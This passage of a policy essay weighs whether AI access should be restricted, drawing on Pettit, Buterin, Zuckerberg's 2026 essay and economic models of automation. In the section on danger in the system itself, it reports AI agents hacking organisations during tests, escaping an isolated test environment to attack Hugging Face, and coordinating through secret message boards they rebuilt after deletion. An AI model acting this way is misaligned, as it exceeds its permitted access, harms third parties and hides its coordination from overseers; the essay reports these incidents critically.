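National laws help less when the effects cross borders, because the country most optimistic about the technology will tend to permit it. A strict American law on publishing weights would leave the decision to Chinese developers and their government. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting a vote on such a step to those who can take it, but see a moral case for including everyone it would affect. For AI, the narrower vote would include a few dozen companies at most and leave out nearly every country.

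The same mathematics can count against restriction. If any one member of a group can block a step, the most pessimistic member decides, as sometimes happens with vetoes in the UN Security Council. A country that wants to use advanced AI may need approval from an export licensing authority, a chip supplier, a cloud company and a model developer. With five such gatekeepers, each as error-prone as the agents in the model, at least one would block a step with a true value of +1 about 58% of the time.

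People who defied their peers have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember such successes better than the failures. This is possible, but they have no count of either, so the unilateralist's curse is a better reason to consult others before an irreversible step than to always defer to the majority.

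### Misuse and danger in the system itself

Restricting access works best against misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm, because it leaves fewer people able to do so. But an AI system may also do harm that nobody asked for, and this danger exists as soon as the developer runs the system, even if no one else can use it.

Several incidents in 2026 were of this kind. Platformer's August newsletter column *Superintelligence is a dragon* describes how Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked people and organisations during routine cybersecurity tests. An OpenAI agent also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, after escaping a test environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. OpenAI's agents had coordinated through secret message boards and set up new ones when OpenAI deleted the first. These agents were working inside OpenAI, so a ban on foreign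 customers would not have stopped them.

Having fewer users still reduces this danger a little, because a system that runs less often has fewer opportunities to go wrong. But for this danger, the *n* in the formula is mostly the number of developers. If three developers each have a 1% risk of losing control of a model, the total risk is about 3% whether they sell access to ten countries or a hundred. Restriction could increase the danger, since a country that can't rent a frontier model has more reason to build its own.

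The remedies have to apply to developers. When OpenAI concluded in August that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Platformer believes this was the first time an AI company had publicly said it was limiting its own use of a model.

### Dependence on a supplier who may say no

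Restricting access also reduces freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to someone else's will, even a benevolent one. Isaiah Berlin had compared a free choice to a row of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never does, everyone who walks through depends on the doorkeeper's permission, and Pettit thinks this dependence makes them unfree.

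A health ministry that rents a foreign model is in a similar position. Even if the supplier charges a fair price and has never interrupted the service, the minister might hesitate to fine it for breaching patient privacy if the company could respond by switching off the referral system.

Pettit extends the idea to whole peoples in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016). Stronger states, international agencies and multinational corporations can dominate a people if they can remove or penalise its options at their discretion. He argues that this matters because citizens do not fully control a state that outsiders control. His test is whether countries' representatives can talk frankly to each other and to outside bodies, without having to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant".

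Pettit limits non-domination to choices that all peoples can exercise together, which excludes harming other peoples. He does not count limits that a country accepts by treaty as domination. A country therefore can't appeal to non-domination to demand a tool for designing pathogens, but it can object if another government decides on its behalf which tools it may have.

A company might answer that it takes nothing away when it declines to sell something. Pettit's definitions partly support this reply, because he says that an offer someone is free to refuse only adds an option. It is hard to accuse a developer of dominating a country it has never served. The accusation is more plausible against a supplier that can withdraw a service after hospitals have come to rely on it, and less plausible if the hospitals can easily switch to another supplier.

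So the argument supports a choice of suppliers, or models that a country can run itself, more strongly than it supports access as such. A ministry with a free subscription has access but still depends on the company. Unlike an argument from basic needs, this one also applies to rich countries, since a German ministry can depend on an American supplier as much as a Kenyan one can.

Using AI can create further dependence. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, partly because companies and their algorithms can influence elections. If so, giving more people access to one company's system could leave them less free in Pettit's sense, even though it lets them do more.

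### Spreading power and strengthening defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes both dangers seriously. His *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, pocket testers detect a virus in the air, any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions, and filters slow the spread. Only about 60% of people follow the basic precautions, but that is enough to end the outbreak.

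He thinks decentralisation alone would fail. If attacking is easier than defending, a world with many powerful actors faces either catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. He also objects to central control, because the centre can be the source of the danger. In his view, the militaries most likely to build a catastrophic AI would be exempt from most safety laws. His other example is Covid-19, which he says may have come from government-funded research, though that is disputed.

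The case for wide access therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence, which the simple formula leaves out. But nobody can reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones in advance, because a program that finds flaws in software is defensive if the owner runs it first and offensive if a thief does.

Buterin proposes a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an authorisation each week. The signatures would authorise either every chip or none, so nobody could use them to shut down only one country's chips. The shutdown would also restrict developers, unlike a ban on foreign customers.

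Requiring all three signatures would let any one of the bodies halt most of the world's AI, which is the veto problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Buterin might accept some mistaken pauses to lower the chance of missing a necessary one, but hospitals that relied on the chips would need a backup.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, believes that AI safety depends on distributing power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026, he argues that no single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. He would rather give everyone a superintelligent agent that pursues its owner's goals and let people check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity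 with too much control*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others talk about.

In his main thought experiment, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win a bad case in court, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. This treats legal AI as a positional good, meaning its value to one side depends on what the other side has. But his conclusion requires the lawyers to be about equally good, and he plans to auction extra compute to people who want more than the free version. A landlord who can pay for a hundred times as much legal research as the tenant may still have the better lawyer.

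Zuckerberg makes the same argument about computer security. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix flaws. This is plausible in the long run, especially if AI can prove that most software is secure. In the meantime, a small hospital may take months to install a fix for a flaw that an attacker can exploit in an afternoon. Zuckerberg accepts that critical systems need a head start, and he wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can prepare.

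The argument is weakest for biology. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there are few precedents for judging the risk, and he prefers to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He says the strategy should change if harmful cases begin to appear. That may be reasonable for small incidents that give warning, but it is no use if the first harmful case is a pandemic.

Zuckerberg also describes how his balance could collapse. An AI that improves itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each unit of compute. With 1% of the world's compute, such a system would have slightly more effective capacity than everyone using the other 99%. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough compute to keep up with self-improving rivals while reserving most of it for individuals. But a few companies would then control a large share of the world's compute,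 and individuals would have to trust them to keep it available.

### Replies to Zuckerberg

Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg has turned AI safety into a question of who has power, when it should also be about whether people can control the systems at all. In Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asks why anyone expects to control something far more capable, and wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI.

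Zuckerberg expects many agents with different owners to restrain one another. He also argues that if billions of people trust their agents with sensitive tasks, the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests must already have been solved. That doesn't follow, because people might trust an agent on the grounds that it had been useful so far. Even an agent that served its owner faithfully could harm other people.

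Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, replying from Southeast Asia in a piece for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, question whether a company can simply supply access to everyone. Using AI requires chips, electricity, telecommunications and skills, and Singapore has far more of these than many of its neighbours. They also doubt that spreading AI through one company spreads power. Users may be able to do more, but the company that controls their AI agents may gain even more influence over them and their governments.

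Trajano and Luyt point to Facebook's record. In 2015, Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries, arguing that everyone deserved such tools. UN investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar, and the platform amplified disinformation around the 2022 elections in the Philippines. Trajano and Luyt argue that rapid expansion with poor moderation allowed harms to grow, not that subsidised access caused them. A personal agent differs from a social network, but the comparison is relevant to a plan that again depends on one company reaching billions of people quickly.

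Even supporters of open models share some of this distrust. Fight for the Future (2026), an American digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI protects people against oligarchs controlling everything. But its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's AI, even if it were fully open. He said he hoped for as much competition as possible. Competition fits Pettit's argument better than Zuckerberg's plan does, because a person with several independent suppliers depends less on any one of them.

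The title of Zuckerberg's essay, "The Future is for Everyone", is also hard to reconcile with the foreign policy it proposes. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open-source models, but he wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips because they slow foreign AI developers. He also wants the American government to have early access to new models and possibly a period of advantage in using them. TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* argues that giving power to everyone contradicts assigning the leading role to the United States, its allies and Meta.

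Chip controls matter especially because a laboratory that can download Meta's model may still lack the machines to run it at scale. Zuckerberg's safety argument also relies on defenders having more compute than attackers, and the controls reduce the compute available to defenders in the restricted country. He can defend the controls as a way to keep democracies ahead of their rivals, but that defense treats AI as a strategic good. Platformer adds that the controls happen to help Meta compete with Chinese open-weight developers, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but doesn't refute it.

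### Restricting capabilities, users or countries

The risk calculation most strongly supports restricting particular capabilities, such as help with designing pathogens, because one misuse could kill a great many people and wide access does little for defence. Most users would lose almost nothing. A clinic, for example, can sort referrals without knowing how to make a virus more contagious. If the same limit applies in the developer's own country, foreigners have less reason to regard it as domination. The limit is easier to maintain on a hosted service than on a model with published weights, which people can retrain to do what its developer tried to prevent.

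Hacking ability is a harder case because defenders need it too. A temporary restriction makes sense if it gives them time to repair their systems. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected cyber defenders, and Anthropic ran a similar programme for Mythos. But if all the selected defenders are in one country, a bank in Jakarta may face attackers with new tools before it has any of its own. The reason for giving defenders a head start therefore applies to foreign defenders too.

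Restricting particular users is most effective when a few of them account for most of the risk and a supplier can identify them. Identifying them can require identity checks and monitoring, which reduce privacy. Buterin warns that if the law makes developers liable for misuse, they may respond by surveilling users or shutting out large regions of the world. He prefers to put liability on users, and suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, so that they have a reason to secure it. He concedes that some users could never pay for a catastrophe, and a lawsuit would not deter a terrorist who expected to die.

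The case for restricting whole countries is weaker if the worry is misuse by individuals. Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, and a national ban excludes students and hospitals while leaving dangerous people in permitted countries with access. The case is stronger if the danger is the foreign government, which might, for example, use the model to attack its neighbours. That argument is about rivalry between states, and it requires evidence about the particular government, which can't be inferred from the number of actors.

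Non-domination counts most strongly against this kind of restriction, especially when one government can impose it at its own discretion, as with the American order of June 2026. Pettit holds that only states that represent their people have a claim to non-domination. *The Domination of States* argues instead that anyone who dominates even an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, who lose some of their power to decide how they are governed. On that view, people living under a dictatorship still have an objection to a foreign ban.

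A limit that countries accept by treaty, as most have done in nuclear non-proliferation, is less open to the objection than one that a single government imposes. Without a treaty, a government could still reduce its own discretion by naming the capability it considers dangerous, publishing its reasons as far as security allows, and letting the restriction expire unless new evidence justifies renewing it.

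## Whether intelligence differs in kind from other goods

People who think intelligence differs in kind from other goods argue that AI helps to produce more AI, that its value depends partly on what other people have, that it can replace the labour that gives workers and poor countries their bargaining power, and that it acts on dispositions its supplier has trained into it. Their case rests on more than danger. A government that restricts a model because it could help someone make a weapon is treating AI much as it treats dynamite, which is otherwise a fairly ordinary good. One stick is as useful as the next, and a licensed quarry pays the market price.

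These features bear on whether AI is an ordinary commodity, but a claim to AI doesn't depend on them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's examples include the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations. Women in difficult labour had a strong claim to forceps, even though forceps are a simple tool.

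Each of the four features also appears in some familiar goods, so the case that intelligence differs in kind depends on how strongly AI has them.

| Feature of AI | Familiar goods that share it |
|---|---|
| It helps to produce more of itself | Seed corn, machine tools |
| Its value depends partly on what rivals have | Barristers, advertising |
| It can replace labour that gives people bargaining power | Power looms |
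| It acts on dispositions that its supplier chose | Staff from an outside contractor |

### Intelligence that helps to produce more intelligence

AI developers use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train the next model. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress accelerates. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, AI does the research that improves AI. Ordinary goods can also help produce more of their own kind, as when a lathe makes parts for another lathe, but the world's stock of lathes has never doubled every few months.

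Faster progress makes any delay more costly. Suppose a country always uses models six months older than the leader's, while capability doubles at a steady rate. The country's capability, as a share of the leader's, is

2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Level of a country six months behind |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 84% |
| 12 months | 71% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 25% |

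The delay is the same in every row. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, compares this to a cycling race, where a thirty-second gap covers much more road once the riders are going downhill.

The percentages mean something only if "capability" is a quantity that can double. A test score can't always double, because a model that gets 80% of the questions right can't get 160%. The length of the tasks that an AI agent can finish can double, but an agent that manages two-hour tasks may be much more or much less than twice as useful as one that manages one-hour tasks. The best candidate is probably useful work per unit of compute. A country at 25% would then get a quarter as much work from each chip, and could match the leader by using four times as many chips, but only on tasks that its older model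 can do at all.

Coefficient Giving applies the same reasoning to national income, though the delay it considers is in using AI, not in getting access to models. In its central scenario, AI and robots fully automate the leading countries' economies over 15 years, growth there reaches about 18% a year, and poor countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. A rough check gives a similar answer. A country ten years behind has 82% of the leader's income if both grow at 2% a year, 61% at 5%, and 19% at 18%.

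Poor countries lag in this model mainly because automation pays less where wages are low. In the essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, but loses money in Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. The lag equals the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings a country needs. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in one country than in another, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years. That lag in use would remain even if the country got every new AI model on the day of its release.

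The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. It also concedes that its main argument fails if AI automates office work but not physical work, since poor countries could then specialise in exporting physical goods. A gap caused only by a delay also shrinks when progress slows. The country at 25% in the table would return to 84% if the doubling time went back to two years, unless the leader had used its advantage to gain something permanent.

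It is also uncertain how strongly AI speeds up its own development. Coefficient Giving's technical note on the model says that the feedback makes a large acceleration possible, but its size also depends on investment, energy, land and materials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved very quickly. But agents that only write the code and run the experiments already shorten the wait for the next model.

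This feature therefore distinguishes AI from flour mainly for companies that use AI to build more AI. A health ministry that rents a model to sort referrals gets no such feedback. Fast progress matters to the ministry because it makes a promise of last year's model less valuable than it sounds. But the ministry isn't worse off in absolute terms, since in six months it will have what the leader has today. It has reason to mind the leader's fourfold advantage only if the two are competing or if earlier access would have saved some of its patients.

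### A contract and a clinic

Two construction firms are bidding for a contract that would bring the winner a profit of $1 million. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined AI capability. With one unit each, both have an even chance. If only one firm upgrades to two units, its chance rises to two thirds and its rival's falls to one third, so neither can safely refuse to upgrade. If both upgrade, the chances are even again, and each firm is worse off by the price of the upgrade.

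Suppose two clinics each detect 80 of every 100 cancers among their patients, and a better model would raise this to 90. If both buy the model, each detects ten more per 100, and the second clinic's purchase doesn't reduce the first clinic's gain.

Whether AI is a positional good depends on how it is used. Sharp and colleagues expect positional uses to become more common as people hand over contests to AI agents, which can negotiate, bid and plan against one another. They see this direct competition as one of two differences between agents and earlier digital tools. The other is scale, because someone who runs many agents is more like the manager of a workforce than the owner of a good tool. A company could use thousands of agents to flood a public consultation with submissions, or to press every customer for a slightly higher price.

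One objection is that people have always hired help for contests. A rich litigant can afford a better barrister, and few people conclude from this that legal advice differs in kind from other services. Sharp and colleagues recognise that societies tolerate large inequalities of this sort, and they leave open whether AI agents require a stricter standard. AI agents differ from barristers in at least one relevant way. A brilliant barrister has time for only so many cases, so most small disputes go ahead without one, but copies of a brilliant agent could take all of them if there were enough compute.

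The calculation for the two firms also leaves out the customer. If better AI helps both firms design a cheaper bridge, the city buying it gains even though neither firm does. Upgrades are most wasteful when the competition produces nothing of value to anyone else, as when two companies each use large numbers of AI agents to lobby the same official.

Sharing a basic agent can help the weaker side even in a contest. Suppose one firm has four units of capability and the other has one, so the stronger firm wins 80% of the time. If both double their capability, the stronger firm still wins 80% of the time. If both instead gain three units, they have seven and four, and the stronger firm's chance falls to about 64%. Giving everyone a free agent is like adding the three units, while a price cut that lets every customer buy twice as much is like the doubling. Sharp and colleagues describe what a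 basic agent could do for people with little money, such as filling in forms, finding benefits they are entitled to and spotting deceptive prices. They also cite research finding that adding more agents of the same kind brings sharply diminishing returns, which limits how much a rich user can gain by running many of them.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, argues that it is misleading to think of nations as competing the way the leading AI companies do, in something close to a zero-sum game for market share. Growth in Vietnam does not make Britain poorer, and both may gain from trading components and services. This is right about most of the economy but less convincing for armed forces, cyberattacks and trade negotiations, where one country's improvement can be another's loss.

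So AI meets the test for an ordinary commodity in uses such as medical care, but not in competitive ones. A country equipping its clinics with AI can be fairly indifferent to how good other countries' models are, but it has to consider them when equipping its trade negotiators.

### Labour and the bargaining power of poor countries

Many poor countries have little to sell except natural resources and labour. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, a garment worker in a developing country may earn $3 a day, compared with $150 for an American. That difference brought factories to East Asia, along with skills, tax revenue and foreign currency. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) ask what happens to such countries if machines make cheap labour less valuable.

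In their simplest model, capital K and labour L together produce world output Y:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is the share of tasks that machines do, and also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The wage is (1 − α)Y/L. Automation raises α, which affects the wage in two opposite ways. Output grows, but workers get a smaller share of it. A small increase in α lowers the wage if

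K/L < e^(1/(1−α))

Suppose there are two units of capital per worker, and automation raises α from one third to one half. World output rises by 12%, but the wage falls by 16%, and so does the income of a country that exports only the products of its labour. With ten units of capital per worker, the same change raises output by 47% and the wage by 10%. Whether automation hurts workers in this model therefore depends on the amount of capital per worker.

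The owners of capital gain more than the workers lose, so they could compensate the workers and still be better off. Within one country, a government can arrange this through taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution does so across borders, so a whole nation can lose from progress that enriches the world. They expect some emerging economies, such as China, to gain because those economies already depend less on cheap labour.

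Their long-run conclusion is more hopeful. When automation makes capital more profitable, people invest more, and the additional capital raises wages. Workers end up better off if labour is the only input that people cannot accumulate and the return on capital settles back to its old level. But if land or minerals are scarce, their owners may take all the gains, leaving workers permanently worse off.

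More recent models also differ on the direction of the effect. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that workers' share of income in twelve industrialised economies is higher than the share that would maximise their wages, so some further automation would raise their pay. These economies have a lot of capital, like the second example above. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a Latin American economy where about half the workforce has informal jobs, such as street vending. In this model, cheaper imported AI creates more formal jobs if it complements formal workers, but pushes more people into informal work if it replaces them.

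AI may also replace a different kind of labour from the kind that most worried Korinek and Stiglitz. So far it is better at office work than at manual work, and rich countries have more office workers. *What will AI do to global inequality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a standard trade model in which AI can substitute perfectly for skilled workers. As AI becomes abundant, skilled pay falls towards unskilled pay everywhere, and wages in rich and poor countries converge. Poor countries grow richer in absolute terms, but total incomes still diverge because most of the profits from AI go to owners in rich countries. To stop inequality from rising, poor countries would have to receive around two thirds of AI's profits, and they now own a low single-digit percentage of AI capital.

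If ownership matters this much, renting AI could leave a country poorer than doing without it. Suppose an accounting firm in São Paulo charges clients $100 for a job and pays its staff $60. It then replaces the staff with a foreign AI agent that costs $45. The owner gains $15, but $45 leaves the country, so domestic income from the job falls from $100 to $55. The country comes out ahead only if the former staff earn more than $45 in other work.

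Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models this for a whole economy. Displaced workers at first move to other jobs, and wages fall. Eventually the wage reaches a floor below which people would rather not work. After that, greater use of foreign AI agents in local services always lowers domestic income if the agents' costs stay the same. Exporters are different because AI can help them sell more abroad and so earn the foreign currency that pays for it. Using Brazilian accounts, he finds that more AI in local services lowers the real value of what the country produces if the foreign supplier captures more than about 15% of the saving from replacing people, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 66%. He has no data on what share suppliers actually capture.

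People in the model may still consume more, because cheaper accounting leaves them with more money for other things. But Levy Yeyati also describes a trap. Once a country has stopped training accountants, it can't easily go back to human ones, so the supplier can charge more when the contract comes up for renewal. A few years of importing flour doesn't create the same trap, because people don't forget how to farm in that time.

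### The intelligence curse

The same worry applies to citizens' bargaining power within their own country. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, starts from the idea that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can remove or threaten those in power. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more. If AI can do all the work, the government can tax a few AI companies instead, and spending on schools no longer brings in any money.

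The essays compare this with states that live mainly on oil or minerals. Such states often neglect their people, but there are exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers and similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, attribute such differences to rulers' fear of revolt.

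These exceptions show that resource income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. The essays answer that AI would be worse than oil. An oil field eventually runs dry, which gives the state a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to serve as soldiers and officials. If AI can do those jobs too and spot revolts early, the threat of revolt that may have helped Omanis would disappear.

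When *The Intelligence Curse* appeared as a series on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted its evidence from resource-rich states, because Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause. Another thought that economic pressures work slowly, and that people were more likely to lose control through an AI-enabled coup or propaganda campaign. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier once the economy no longer needs people, and that economic pressure could act quickly if AI progress is fast. Economic pressure and coups could therefore both be dangers, but the reply doesn't show which deserves more attention.

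Pensioners are a more awkward case for the theory. Most of them no longer work, yet politicians in democracies compete for their support because they vote. The vote could also protect a population that had stopped working altogether, if elections survive. One possible reply is that pensioners live among workers, whose strikes and taxes help to keep elections meaningful, and no country has tested democracy without that support. The intelligence curse is therefore a serious risk if AI replaces nearly all labour, but the theory poorly describes a world in which AI replaces only some of it.

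Of the four features, this one would set AI furthest apart from ordinary goods, because people who buy a good such as flour don't lose their jobs to it. But it supports claims to income, ownership or political rights better than it supports a claim to access. A free chatbot would not restore a garment worker's wages, and the local services Levy Yeyati describes would lose income by using more foreign AI. Access helps most when the AI makes people's own work more valuable, and the essays want developers to spread that kind of AI.

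### Dispositions that come with the product

Unlike flour, an AI agent may have a tendency to compromise, because training shapes how it behaves as well as what it can do. Sharp and colleagues count an agent's disposition as part of its quality and note that the best disposition depends on the job. Aggression may help an agent that negotiates prices but would be a fault in one that answers complaints.

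Suppose a country's procurement office uses a foreign company's agent to negotiate 5,000 contracts worth $200,000 each. If training has made the agent slightly too willing to settle, and it needlessly concedes 1% of each contract's value, the country loses $10 million. This might happen without anyone intending it, for example because the company tried to make the agent polite. A human negotiator can have the same weakness, but it affects only that person's contracts, while every copy of the agent repeats it.

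The supplier could also introduce differences deliberately. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might require companies to sell foreigners export versions with weaker planning ability or less autonomy. A buyer who knows about these limits can bargain for a lower price. A disposition that the buyer cannot see, such as a slight preference for the supplier's own products, would be more troubling.

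The best objection is that none of this is new. Governments hire foreign consultants whose loyalties are uncertain, and children learn from textbooks that reflect their publishers' opinions. Buyers can also protect themselves. The procurement office could tell its agent to bargain harder, retrain an open-weight model, or give two companies' agents the same past negotiations and compare the results. Such a comparison is good at finding an agent that always concedes too much, but it may miss one that does so only in rare circumstances or that changes with the supplier's next update.

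AI agents differ in their dispositions, which makes them less interchangeable than flour, though perhaps no less interchangeable than consultants. Two agents with the same test scores may act differently for the people who depend on them. The difference matters little when a person checks each result, as a doctor might check a suggested diagnosis, but it matters a great deal when the agent acts alone. Access to the best model is then not enough, because the user also needs a way to test the agent and an alternative if it fails.

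### AI as a normal technology

The most influential case against treating AI as something radically new is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists best known for their scepticism about claims made for AI, contrast their view with the idea of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They use "normal" broadly, to include electricity and the internet. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

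They argue that an invention affects the economy in three stages. Somebody discovers a principle, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations learn to use them. The last stage is usually the slowest, because it involves retraining staff, changing laws and working out who is responsible for mistakes. A better model doesn't remove these obstacles. For instance, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years.

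Narayanan (2026) compared AI's scale with that of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a machine learning conference. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he discussed his argument that past technological revolutions are similar enough to serve as a guide. By November, Kapoor and colleagues described advanced AI as transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still expect the pace of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they want institutions to reform so that people can benefit sooner.

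Slow adoption is a strong argument against predictions of sudden mass unemployment. A hospital that takes three years to approve a new records system will not replace its staff within a few months. Slow adoption also gives governments time to adjust taxes and training before the intelligence curse could take hold.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about inequality between countries, because some will adopt more slowly than others. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are similar to the ones that produce Coefficient Giving's ten-year lag. If a rich country's hospitals take three years to adopt a system and a poor country's take thirteen, the gap between the countries can grow even if AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also has little bearing on contests between agents, because a trading firm or an army can adopt a better model faster than a hospital can, and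 has more reason to do so.

A technology can be normal without being an ordinary commodity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against treating AI as unprecedented, but someone could accept their argument and still regard AI as a strategic good, like the electricity grid. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make AI more like a commodity. However, that prediction about supply doesn't follow from slow adoption.

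### Falling prices and intelligence on a meter

Economists have a simpler reason to expect AI to become ordinary. If many companies offer similar models, competition will push prices close to the cost of running the machines. *What will AI do to global inequality* acknowledges in a note that, with unlimited supply and a competitive market, the price of artificial skilled labour would fall to roughly the cost of electricity. The gains would then go to users instead of AI's owners, and the essay's main reason to expect incomes to diverge would disappear. The essay predicts that owners will probably keep enough market power to prevent this.

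Some evidence supports the optimistic view. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, and several companies can host the same open model. A supplier facing this competition would struggle to capture much of the saving in Levy Yeyati's model, or to raise the price at renewal if its customers can switch easily. Competition also weakens the worry about dispositions, since a buyer who distrusts one agent can try another.

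But how close these substitutes are depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every two years, a model three months behind is at about 92% of the leader's level. If it doubles every three months, the same model is at about half, which may not be enough in a contest. Bills also may not shrink as the price per unit falls, because agents that work for hours use far more units than a chatbot does. Coefficient Giving observes that the cost of using AI at scale now strains even rich companies.

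Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a future in which people buy intelligence on a meter, as they buy electricity or water. Companies already charge for AI in this way, usually by the *token*, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The comparison also fits many uses of AI. A firm summarising a thousand invoices, for example, can buy tokens much as it buys electricity, from the cheapest supplier whose model is good enough.

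The comparison with electricity is weaker as a description of what the customer is buying. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever power station produced it. A thousand tokens from one model may solve a problem that a million tokens from another cannot, so the token count measures how much text the model processed, not how much intelligence the customer received. Models also have tendencies in how they behave, which electricity does not. And one company's access to AI may reduce the value of another's, which doesn't usually happen with electricity.

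Even if intelligence became a utility, it would not be an entirely ordinary commodity. Many governments limit what electricity and water companies may charge, require them to serve every household in their area, and restrict when they may disconnect someone, because people depend on the service and often can't change supplier. AI companies generally choose their customers and can cut off their access. If people come to depend on AI as they depend on electricity, the comparison with a utility supports giving customers similar protection, including some whom a company or its government would rather not serve.

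## Whether access should be allocated by price

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about which goods may properly be allocated by price. Their arguments bear mainly on whether AI capability is an ordinary commodity, though arguing that a good should be allocated by need also implies that people who need it have some claim to it.

Charging for a good is different from giving it to the highest bidder. A pharmacy charges for insulin, but it does not auction the last box to the diabetics in the queue. *Moral limits of what exactly* (2024) argues that critics of markets often leave it unclear what they object to, and it distinguishes commodification from marketisation, among other things. Few people mind that AI companies charge for their services. It is harder to decide who should get compute when there is not enough for everyone who wants it.

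### Why some goods should not go to the highest bidder

The American economist James Tobin argued in 1970 that society should distribute certain scarce goods less unequally than people's ability to pay for them, even if it tolerates unequal incomes. He called this view *specific egalitarianism* because it concerns specific goods rather than wealth in general. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand, 2003) describes how Tobin favored cash payments for the poor, as Milton Friedman did, but also wanted goods essential to life and citizenship to be provided outside the market. Votes are the clearest case. Tobin pointed out that basic economic reasoning can show that buying and selling votes benefits both sides, yet democracies forbid it. The economist Arthur Okun noticed the same double standard in *Equality and Efficiency*, reissued by Brookings (2016), where he observed that all Americans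 can count on the fire department but must find a job or go hungry.

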